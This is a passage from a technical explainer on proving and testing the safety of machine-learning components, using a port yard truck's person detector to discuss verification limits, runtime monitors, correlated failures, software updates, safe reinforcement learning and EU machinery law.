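| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.8 per cent | 84 per cent | 66 per cent |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 per cent | 57 per cent | 35 per cent |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.4 per cent | 41 per cent | 28 per cent |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so making a network provably resistant to small disturbances greatly reduces its accuracy. A truck's detector that resisted such disturbances but missed far more people would be worse overall.

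The permitted changes are also much smaller than those that occur as a camera moves. One benchmark in the competition covers camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the yard truck travels in about 2.4 millionths of a second at 15 km/h. Another benchmark contains a simplified object detector that uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a camera on a vehicle records images of a million pixels or more.

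The main limitation would remain even if the tools were much faster. Let $S$ be the set of all inputs for which somebody has proved that the network's answer is correct. The failure probability $f$ then satisfies

$$f \le 1 - P(S)$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability, under the operational profile, that an input in service belongs to $S$. To meet the truck's limit by proof alone, $S$ would have to contain all but 2.5 in ten million of the encounters. Proofs around 10,000 photographs cover almost none, because tomorrow's image of a worker will differ from every one of them by far more than 3 per cent in many pixels. The bound then says only that the failure probability is at most about 1. A worker in an unfamiliar rain cape is not a slightly brighter version of a worker in a yellow jacket.

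The share of test images with a proof, such as 66 per cent, is useful for comparing networks. But like ordinary accuracy, it is a statistic from a sample, so it depends on how representative the test images are.

Some researchers try to enlarge $S$ with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the network being checked estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can then check the estimate for every picture generated from a given range of those five numbers, which is a much more meaningful set than one photograph with noise. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never produces foggy pictures. Finding out whether the generator covers real conditions again requires data.

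### Where proofs are useful

The same inequality explains why proof works well for control. A controller often has only a few numerical inputs, and physics limits their ranges, so $S$ can include every state in which the system is meant to operate. The operational profile then hardly matters, because the property holds however often each state occurs. In one of the competition's benchmarks, which covers control tasks with two to six state variables, the goal is to prove that a system that starts in a safe state can never leave the set of safe states.

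Even here, the proof is about a model of the machine. In a drone stability benchmark, a neural network approximates the drone's motion, so the result holds for the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. But engineers can check a model with six variables against measurements much more easily than a model of everything a camera might see.

Developers can also build a property into a model instead of proving it afterwards. *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints* (Agrell, 2019) does this for the statistical models from the previous section, with properties such as "braking distance never falls as speed rises". The method enforces the property at a finite number of points, chosen so that it holds everywhere else with high probability. This is weaker than a proof, but the method also calculates how probable the property is given the data alone.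 A very low value is a sign that the engineers' physical assumption may be wrong.

In the yard truck, a small network could choose the speed from four numbers: the distance to the nearest person, the current speed, the slope and the load. Developers could realistically prove that the network always leaves enough room to stop, given a correct model of the brakes. They could then allocate nearly all of the permitted 2.5 failures in ten million encounters to the brakes and the detector. The detector supplies the distance to the nearest person, and no comparable proof exists for it.

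## Adding safeguards around the learned component

Nobody can prove that the yard truck's detector will report every worker, so the builders also have to limit the harm when it misses one. They can make the truck itself less dangerous, add equipment that catches the detector's mistakes, or warn the workers.

### The order of risk reduction

ISO/IEC put these measures in a fixed order, with safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A safer design usually stays effective. Even well-designed guards can fail, though, and people sometimes bypass them, while users may not follow instructions. Information must not replace a design measure or a guard.

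In the port, the first safeguard is a lower speed limit. The truck takes 5 metres to stop at 15 km/h but about 2.7 metres at 10 km/h, when it also carries less than half the energy. The limit should be built into the motor so that it holds whatever the detector reports. For a robot arm, the equivalent is a motor too weak to crush a hand. The second safeguard is a device that stops the truck when the detector has missed somebody. Horns, painted walkways and training come last, but they still matter because the port's figures are based on nine in ten workers getting clear when the braking fails.

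ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk must not make another intolerable, as braking hard enough to throw off a container might.

### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

Engineers often combine a learned component with a runtime monitor in an arrangement that Salako and Muhammad call "Doer/Checker/Fallback". In the truck it would work as follows:

1. The learned software proposes an action, such as carrying on at 15 km/h.
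2. A simpler checker compares the proposal with its own information and accepts or rejects it.
3. A selector passes an accepted proposal to the motor and brakes.
4. If the checker rejects the proposal, the selector switches to a fallback, which brings the truck to a safe state, usually a standstill.

Much of the safety argument then rests on the simpler parts, but each part still needs its own evidence:

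| Part | What its makers must show |
|---|---|
| Learned proposer | How often it proposes something unsafe |
| Checker | How often it accepts an unsafe proposal, how often it rejects a safe one, and that it decides in time |
| Selector | That it obeys the checker, because the fallback is useless otherwise |
| Fallback | That it reaches a safe state from every situation in which the checker may call on it, without relying on the learned part |

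A checker can make few errors overall and still accept too many of the unsafe proposals, and the share it accepts is the figure that matters for safety. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log in which a checker makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If only 100 of the proposals were unsafe, the checker accepted 2 per cent of the unsafe ones.

The fallback is hardest to design where no safe state exists. A truck can stop (though not on a railway crossing), but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Its fallback therefore needs its own reliability requirement. Suppose a checker rejects the learned controller once in 1,000 flight hours, and the fallback then has to fly the aircraft for an hour. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours allows the fallback to fail at most once in a million such hours. False alarms also hand control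 to the fallback, so if the checker intervenes ten times as often, the fallback must be ten times as reliable.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes an industrial version that the German research institute developed for Hitachi. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error, which does not guarantee safe movements. The institute listed the planner's possible weaknesses and surrounded it with an "AI Safety Envelope" of protective, monitoring and checking functions.

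Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and using them all worked better than using any one alone. The arm finished its task less often, because the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have been safe without it. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable. The test was suited to comparing measures, but it could not support a strict safety claim. Even 10,000 scenarios without an accident would show only that the simulated arm's accident probability was below about 1 in 3,300, and would not establish this for a real arm.

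### What a scanner does for the yard truck

Suppose the builders fit a laser scanner low on the front of the truck. It measures the distance to whatever is ahead and applies the brakes if anything comes within stopping distance. The scanner has no learned component and can't distinguish a worker from a container, so the truck could not use it to navigate the port, but as a checker it only has to detect that something is there.

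If the scanner misses 1 demand in 100, independently of the detector, an encounter goes wrong only when both fail. The detector may then fail

$$\frac{0.00000025}{0.01} = 0.000025$$

of the time, or 2.5 times in 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence takes 120,000 encounters without a failure instead of 12 million, which is 12 days instead of 1,200. Showing that the scanner misses no more than 1 demand in 100 takes only about 300 demands.

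Two claims with 95 per cent confidence each guarantee only 90 per cent confidence that both are true. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) correct for this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* by testing each part to a higher confidence. For the truck, that raises the testing required to about 148,000 encounters and 370 demands, which still saves a great deal of testing.

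The saving depends on the two devices failing independently, and some conditions can defeat both. Thick fog weakens a laser as well as a camera, and a worker crouching behind a wheel may be invisible to either. Let $\beta$ be the share of the detector's failures that also defeat the scanner, and let $s$ be the scanner's miss rate in all other cases. The detector's failure probability $f$ must then satisfy

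$$f\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,s\big] \le 0.00000025$$

With $\beta$ at 5 per cent and $s$ at 1 per cent, the scanner misses about 6 per cent of the workers whom the detector has missed. The requirement tightens quickly as $\beta$ rises:

| Share of detector failures that also defeat the scanner | Highest allowed failure probability of the detector | Encounters needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 in 100,000 | 120,000 | 12 |
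| 1 per cent | 1.3 in 100,000 | 240,000 | 24 |
| 5 per cent | 4.2 in a million | 710,000 | 71 |
| 20 per cent | 1.2 in a million | 2.5 million | 250 |
| All (the same as no scanner) | 2.5 in ten million | 12 million | 1,200 |

A better scanner hardly helps once most of the remaining failures are ones it shares with the detector. If the scanner also fails in 5 per cent of the cases where the detector fails, but catches all the rest, the port still needs 600,000 encounters. The builders would gain more from a second sensor that works in fog.

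### Showing that failures are not shared

The port also needs evidence that the scanner fails in no more than 5 per cent of detector failures. It would have to observe 59 detector failures, with the scanner working every time, to be 95 per cent confident of this. A detector that fails 4.2 times in a million encounters needs about 14 million encounters to produce 59 failures, which is more than the 12 million needed to test the whole truck directly. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving two components' failures are nearly uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

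The truck's own records would also be biased. The log shows a detector failure when the scanner stops the truck for a worker the detector missed, but if both miss the worker, it shows nothing unusual unless the truck hits somebody or a witness reports it.

Engineers can save time by provoking detector failures on closed ground. They could put dummies in the poses, clothing and light that the detector is known to handle badly, and check whether the scanner stops the truck each time. Fifty-nine such tests might take a week, but the results apply to the port only if the staged failures resemble those that occur there.

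The rest of the argument has to come from the design. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent if the components have separate housings, separate power supplies and good shielding. They reject this assumption for design mistakes, which come from human reasoning and follow no known physical law.

### Do separately built components fail independently?

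In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, in which 27 versions of one program often failed together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI systems as the programmers. They used the same specification, for software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, obtained 48 programs that passed an entry test, and ran each on the same million random inputs.

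At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written by different AI systems in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many contained the same geometric mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle around them.

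Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once per million inputs, so a safety argument that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

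Neural networks show the same pattern. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Even when the two networks had different training data, designs and starting values, the correlation was 0.58. Each network misread about a tenth of the letters, but when one was wrong, the other was wrong about 62 per cent of the time. The correlation was higher, at 0.71, when the networks shared training data, while changing the design or starting values made almost no difference.

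If each of two components fails with a small probability $p$, the probability that both fail is approximately

$$\rho\,p + p^2$$

The first term soon dominates. Even with a correlation of 0.01, a second component can reduce testing by a factor of at most about 100. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors, which lowered the correlation but made the networks less accurate. Their networks were tiny and often wrong, so 0.58 does not predict the value for a truck's detector. But a picture that is hard for one network is probably hard for another, whatever their size.

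*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Their errors agreed more when the models were more accurate. A developer who uses one large model to check another should therefore expect them to share some mistakes.

Failures are less correlated when two detectors use different kinds of sensor. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera-based detector with a laser-based one on the same recorded street scenes, which contained 187,544 objects. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera-based detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the laser-based one missed 15.6 per cent. Both missed the same object in 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their misses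 were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.16, far below the figure for two networks that use the same kind of image.

For the truck, this is as if 14 per cent of the camera's misses automatically made the laser miss too. With that share, the port would need about 1.8 million encounters. A plain scanner may do better, because both of these detectors were learned components and some of the objects were largely hidden from view. It may also do worse in bad weather. Cao and colleagues did not analyse the effects of weather or light.

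To claim the saving in the table, the builders must give the scanner its own connection to the brakes. Many vehicles instead feed camera and laser data into a single network, which can make detection more accurate. But that network produces one result instead of two, so the makers can test only the combination. Even with separate connections, the camera and scanner share the brakes, so brake failures take up part of the 2.5 in ten million however good the scanner is.

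### How well runtime monitors recognise trouble

Many runtime monitors have no second sensor. They examine the learned component's own input, or its internal calculations, for signs that the answer may be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

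- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits of a normal approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor checks whether the picture's brightness, colour saturation and level of detail are within the range of the training pictures.
- An internal monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those that accompanied correct answers in training.

On 2,212 test pictures, the network was wrong about 20.2 per cent. The miss and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published results:

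| Monitor | Wrong answers it accepted | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 77 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Unfamiliar input | 80 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Internal | 80 per cent | 8 per cent |
| All three together | 52 per cent | 39 per cent |

Together the monitors rejected 41 per cent of all pictures, but 10.5 per cent of the pictures still produced an undetected wrong answer. Rejecting 41 per cent at random would have left 12 per cent with undetected wrong answers. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, and they counted an answer as wrong even if it misplaced the runway only slightly, so better results are surely possible. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use.

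The unfamiliar-input monitor was much better at catching errors in artificially damaged pictures, but its success depended on the damage. It caught every error under heavy noise because it rejected every picture, but it missed 85 per cent of the errors under moderate frosted blur.

Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to error in any case. A network may cope well with a picture unlike its training data and still miss a half-hidden person in an ordinary street. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor directly on cases in which a detector had missed somebody. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose image network, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. They set it to give false alarms on 5 per cent of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone:

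| Monitor | People found in accepted pictures, ordinary photographs | People found in accepted pictures, bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 per cent | 66.1 per cent |
| Three standard unfamiliar-input monitors | 65.1 to 65.5 per cent | 67.3 to 68.3 per cent |
| The new monitor | 84.5 per cent | 71.4 per cent |

The standard monitors made almost no difference. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they were trained only on pictures in which the detector found everyone. A simpler monitor trained on the same failures as the new one reached 69.1 per cent on ordinary photographs.

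The new monitor reduced missed people by 57 per cent on ordinary photographs but by only 16 per cent in bad weather, when a truck would need it most. With a monitor like this, the yard truck's detector could fail about 2.3 times as often in good weather and 1.2 times as often in bad weather. With the independent scanner, it could fail 100 times as often, or 17 times as often if 5 per cent of failures were shared. Such monitors are useful additions, but at present they cannot replace a second sensor.

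A monitor also needs time to run. Zimmermann and colleagues note that their method requires running a second large network on every picture. At 15 km/h, each extra tenth of a second adds 42 centimetres to the truck's stopping distance.

### False alarms and handing over to people

If a truck's monitor makes one independent check per second and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the truck will stop needlessly about 180 times an hour. To have only one needless stop in an eight-hour shift, the port needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 29,000. The monitor's makers can nearly always meet such a target by making it less sensitive, but then it misses more of the real failures.

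Needless stops can frustrate port staff and also add substantial risk. Ten a day make 2,500 in a working year. If each had a 1 in 250 million chance of killing the most exposed worker, for example by throwing off a container, the stops alone would reach the limit of 1 in 100,000 per year.

Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator as one possible response to an alarm, which works only if there is time. If an operator in a control room needed five seconds to look at the screen and react, the truck would travel 21 metres in that time, about four times its stopping distance. The truck therefore has to stop before the operator decides whether it may continue.

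Even that decision is hard to make well hundreds of times in a row. Suppose twenty trucks each raise one false alarm a day, and the detector fails 4.2 times in a million encounters. If the fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, a real failure occurs about once every 24 days, so the operator sees about 480 false alarms for every real one. An operator who has learned to press "continue" without looking closely could send the truck into the worker it had stopped for. The port can reduce this danger by having the scanner block the restart until the space in front of the truck is clear.

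## Systems that change or keep learning after release

With a scanner that shares 5 per cent of the detector's failures, the port can show in 71 days that the yard truck's detector fails rarely enough. The result is only useful if the detector and the port stay much the same during those 71 days and afterwards. The failure probability at time $t$ is

$$f_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\, e_t(x)$$

As in the earlier formula, $p_t(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs and $e_t(x)$ marks the inputs that the detector gets wrong, but both can now change over time. A test measures this sum for one period, and the safety argument relies on the measured value still applying in later periods.

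If the detector is frozen but the port changes, $e_t$ stays the same and $p_t$ drifts, so the encounters in the test no longer represent real use. If developers replace the detector every month, $e_t$ jumps on known dates, and the truck no longer uses the function they tested. If the detector learns while it operates, $e_t$ changes all the time in response to the same encounters used to test it, so there is no fixed failure probability to estimate.

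### A frozen detector in a changing port

Drift is the easiest of these changes to handle, because the port can measure it. Let $r$ be the largest factor by which any kind of encounter has become more common. The new failure probability then cannot exceed the old one by more than that factor:

$$f_{\text{new}} \le r\, f_{\text{old}}, \qquad r = \max_x \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

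Suppose 10% of encounters during the test happened at night, and the share rises to 40% in winter. If winter nights are otherwise like the nights in the test, $r$ is 4. A record that supported a limit of 4.2 failures in a million encounters now supports a limit of only about 17 in a million, because all the failures could happen at night. If workers start riding electric scooters, which nobody did during the test, $r$ is infinite and the old record gives no limit.

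A single failure probability for all conditions hides this problem. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) treats a car's chance of a catastrophic failure per mile as typically varying with road conditions, which requires a statistical model with several variables. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2026) criticises predictions from models with only one variable. For the port, this means keeping separate counts for day and night, so engineers can recalculate when the mix of day and night changes.

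The port can also use the scanner's log to watch for drift in the detector. A detector exactly at its limit fails about once every 24 days. If it stayed at that limit, the chance of the scanner having to stop trucks for four or more missed workers in ten days would be only about 1 in 1,100. But the log does not record workers missed by both the detector and the scanner, so the port cannot use it to detect an increase in those failures.

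### A detector that developers replace every month

A version that stays in service for 30 days accumulates 300,000 of the 710,000 encounters needed to support its failure limit with 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence reaches only 72 per cent. The count restarts from zero with the next version, so no version reaches 95 per cent.

Developers can test a new detector within hours by running it on stored images from past encounters, and its answers do not affect what the cameras saw. But they must not have trained it on those encounters, and somebody has to know where the people were, including any whom both the detector and the scanner missed. If every version needs 71 days of fresh recordings, monthly releases use up recordings more than twice as fast as the port produces them. The port could reuse a set withheld from the developers, provided they never learn which encounters caused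 a failure, or it could pool recordings with similar ports.

Repeated testing also increases the chance that at least one detector passes by luck. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a full test. If developers produce twelve such detectors in a year and test each one on fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to handle about 4,600 demands without a failure, to show with 99 per cent confidence that it failed less than once in 1,000. If it failed, programmers would repair the fault and test it again. Giving the repaired program the same test seems cautious, because it ignores all the earlier successes, but it also ignores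 the earlier failure. Their rule makes the length of the second test depend on when the first one ended:

| First failure | Further demands without a failure |
|---|---|
| On the first demand | 6,634 |
| On demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| On demand 2,033 | 4,602 (the same as the original test) |
| On demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests that the program is poor, so the second test has to be longer. Littlewood and Wright do not allow for the repair itself adding a new fault. This omission is serious for a retrained detector, because training on pictures of rain capes can change its answers for people who are not wearing one.

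### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The port would lose much of its evidence if every update made the old record worthless. Developers usually intend an update to improve the system, and an assessor may have good reason to believe that the new version is at least no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference, described in the section on testing, to use such a belief. They gave the two versions separate unknown failure probabilities and let the assessor state how these are related.

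The results depend on exactly what the assessor believes. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who knows from past projects that systems built with a newer method are usually no less safe than those built with an older one. The assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the new system is safe enough. This confidence falls after the old system handles its first demand successfully, and returns to 90 per cent only after about 10 million successes. It then rises until about 500 million successes, after which every further success of the old system lowers confidence in the new one.

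This follows from the assumption, although it looks absurd. The assessor believes only that newer systems are usually no worse than older ones. As evidence grows that this old system is almost perfect, the new one becomes less likely to match it, so this case may be an exception.

The effect disappears if the assessor is confident that the new version is no worse, however good the old version turns out to be. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement". Let $\varphi$ be the assessor's confidence in it. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the formula for a completely new system, from the section on testing, still gives the least possible confidence in the new version, but with $\varphi$ in place of $\theta$. The assessor then needs confidence that the update did no harm, not that the developers met their stricter goal, which is hard to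 justify for a learned component. With a goal a hundred times stricter than the limit, the yard truck's new detector would need:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Encounters without a failure | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 710,000 | 71 |
| 80 per cent | 370,000 | 37 |
| 90 per cent | 180,000 | 18 |
| 95 per cent | None | 0 |

A monthly schedule becomes possible at about 85 per cent. In the last row, the assessor's prior confidence equals the confidence the port wants, so in theory nobody needs to test the new version in operation. But the formula gives the limit approached as the old version's record grows longer, and a record of only one month would support less confidence.

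Assessors can reason about a change of season much as they did about the car that moved to a second city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer, when the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent. In this example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer scenarios. This modest gain levels off as the winter record grows. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

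### Is an update really no worse?

The assumption is easy to defend for some changes. If the port adds an independent scanner that can only apply the brakes, the new truck fails to brake only in encounters where the old one would also have failed. Its failure probability for braking therefore cannot be higher, barring a mistake in the design or the analysis. (The scanner can still cause needless stops, which have risks of their own.)

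Retraining gives no such guarantee because it can change the detector's output for any image, as with the rain capes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance without making it safer.

The developers' record of past updates could provide evidence, but it takes a long time to build up. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of updates do no harm, they would need 29 harmless updates in a row, or almost two and a half years of monthly releases. They would also have to know that each update was harmless. If two versions both handle all 710,000 recorded encounters, the port learns that each probably meets the limit, but not which is better. Developers can compare the versions on more frequent errors, such as single missed images, if they can show that these errors predict the rare failures well.

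Small doubts about individual updates also add up. If each monthly update has an independent 90 per cent chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that all twelve updates in a year are no worse is only 28 per cent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider one change at a time and leave sequences of changes to future work. The port should therefore keep one version in service long enough to build a full record, and compare later versions with that one instead of with the previous month's.

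Engineers can reuse evidence only if they know which version of the system produced it. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging every decision with the software version, the input and the operating conditions, although they accept that this may not always be feasible.

### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

A port could also start with a few trucks and add more as those operate safely. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how quickly it may add them. They ask how much longer a fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap becomes too high, and call this period the "confidence horizon". They do not try to estimate a failure rate for the truck's whole life.

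In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has none, it will never cause a mishap through its design. If it has one, the method assumes the worst about how often the fault shows up. After a period without mishaps, the probability of getting through a further period $k$ times as long is at least

$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

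where $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. The worst value of $x$ lies in between. A fault that shows up often would already have caused a mishap, and one that almost never shows up would do little harm in the next period either.

If the number of trucks grows at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the same evidence covers a shorter period on the calendar. A horizon of $k$ times the past operation then lasts only $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times as long as the past period. With a requirement of 95 per cent confidence, twelve months without a mishap support these horizons:

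| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Horizon with a constant fleet | Horizon with a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 82 per cent | 12 months | 5 months |
| 92 per cent | 5 years | 17 months |
| 93 per cent | 10 years | 28 months |

The long horizons depend almost entirely on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who is already 92 per cent sure needs only a little evidence to reach 95 per cent. The method is more useful for short steps, where it shows how much a modest initial confidence can justify.

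Bishop and colleagues also use it to plan a fleet. Five vehicles operate for two years, and then a factory adds ten a month. With a prior probability of 92 per cent, the horizon drops to 10 months when production starts. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months.

They consider the method suitable for vehicles with simple tasks in closed sites, such as a heavy truck in an open mine. But they think only very simple functions, such as a laser device that brakes for fixed obstacles, could plausibly be free of dangerous faults. The yard truck's scanner misses one demand in 100, so the port cannot claim that the truck is free of such faults. It could make the weaker claim that the truck's failure probability is so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. If the port were 50 per cent sure of that, a month without a failure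 would justify about six more days of operation.

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, so past operation no longer counts as evidence after an update unless somebody can show that the update did no harm. A single mishap also removes all the confidence gained from past operation. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. Developers would then try to repair the fault, but with machine learning each repair may raise or lower the failure probability.

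Gradual release also reduces the total risk more than the risk to each individual. If one truck in twenty gets a new detector, fewer workers are exposed to it, but those who work beside that truck face the full risk of an untested version. The port's risk limit applies to the most exposed worker, so even the first truck with the new detector has to meet it.

### Learning while operating

There is even less evidence when each truck in a fleet learns from its own encounters. Twenty such trucks become twenty different systems with 500 encounters a day each. Even if one of them stopped learning, it would need 1,420 days to complete the test that the whole fleet could finish in 71.

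Most research on safe learning in operation concerns reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to favour the actions that earn more. A yard truck could learn how fast to approach a corner this way, but it would have to try a faster approach to find out whether it is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore takes risks by design. Constrained reinforcement learning adds one of several forms of safety condition.

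The most common form limits expected harm. Developers define a cost for unsafe behaviour and look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while its average total cost stays below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{reward}_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{cost}_t\Big] \le d$$

A standard method subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, and raises the penalty whenever the amount of unsafe behaviour exceeds a set limit. The software therefore has to exceed the limit before the penalty can correct it. The limit holds at best approximately, and only towards the end of training.

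In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, tested such methods on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Robots trained without a constraint earned more reward but far exceeded the limit. The penalty methods came close to the limit by the end of training. Constrained policy optimisation, which is meant to stay near the limit after every update, often failed to meet it because of approximation errors. Even the limit itself is 100,000 times looser per step than the truck's limit is per encounter. Developers should therefore do such training in a simulator and freeze the result before a truck uses it.

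A stricter form limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Suppose a controller may spend an average of 0.01 seconds per shift in an unsafe state. It could meet this limit by being unsafe for one second in one shift out of 100, or for ten seconds in one shift out of 1,000. A limit on the probability per shift could allow the second case and rule out the first. Some methods can keep to such a limit during learning. They start from settings that engineers know to be safe and try a new setting only if a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, predicts with high confidence that it is safe too. The guarantee depends on that model, including its assumption that small changes in speed have small effects.

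Developers can also add a separate program, often called a shield, that checks each proposed action before the truck carries it out and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. In the port, the shield would allow a speed of 10 km/h only if nothing were within the 2.7 metres the truck needs to stop at that speed. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed in small simulated worlds that a shield can enforce a formal safety rule from the first step of learning. Unlike the other forms, a shield does not depend on what the software has learned so far, but it needs a correct model of how the truck moves and correct information about what is in front of it.

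A shield is therefore suitable when the system learns to choose a speed, but not when the detector learns in operation. If nobody can bound how badly the detector might perform after its latest update, the port has to assume that it could miss everyone. The scanner would then be the only protection, and it misses one person in 100, which is 40,000 times the truck's limit of 2.5 failures in ten million. The port could allow unrestricted learning only if the scanner met that limit on its own, which would take 12 million encounters to show.

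### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes vehicles subject to road-vehicle rules, but would probably cover a yard truck that never leaves the port. The maker's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

The regulation allows learning within fixed limits. Makers must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes during a "learning phase". A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and must be correctable at all times. Makers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years and records of these machines' safety-related decisions for one year. These rules come close to requiring a shield, but they set no threshold for how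 probable a hazardous situation must be before a change "could" lead to one.

The list of products with the strictest assessment procedures includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that an independent assessment organisation, called a notified body, must be involved for products on this list.

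The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers models frozen after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does. In its view, the risk comes from learned behaviour being unpredictable, whether or not the learning continues. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it would benefit from this reading. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's agency for safety at work, also describes the category broadly, as AI modules "using learning techniques" for safety functions.

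The wording favours the narrower reading, because a frozen detector has stopped evolving and the passage on risk assessment refers to evolution during the machine's lifecycle. The list's purpose gives some support to the broader reading. One reason for putting a product on the list is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty clearly exists for frozen detectors too.

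The dispute may matter less than it seems for devices that detect people. These devices are also on a second list, and makers of products on that list can avoid assessment by a notified body only if they fully apply official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to the European Commission's minutes, the existing standards on AI have gaps, so even a detector that does not learn after release may need outside assessment for now if it is sold as a protective device.

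The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's main requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the "self-evolving" wording, so the question remains open.

The Commission is also preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports on its news page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. None covers AI safety functions, because the editors had not yet agreed on that text. IBF Solutions also reports that four manufacturers' associations have asked for the entries on self-evolving systems to apply later.

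### Approving changes in advance

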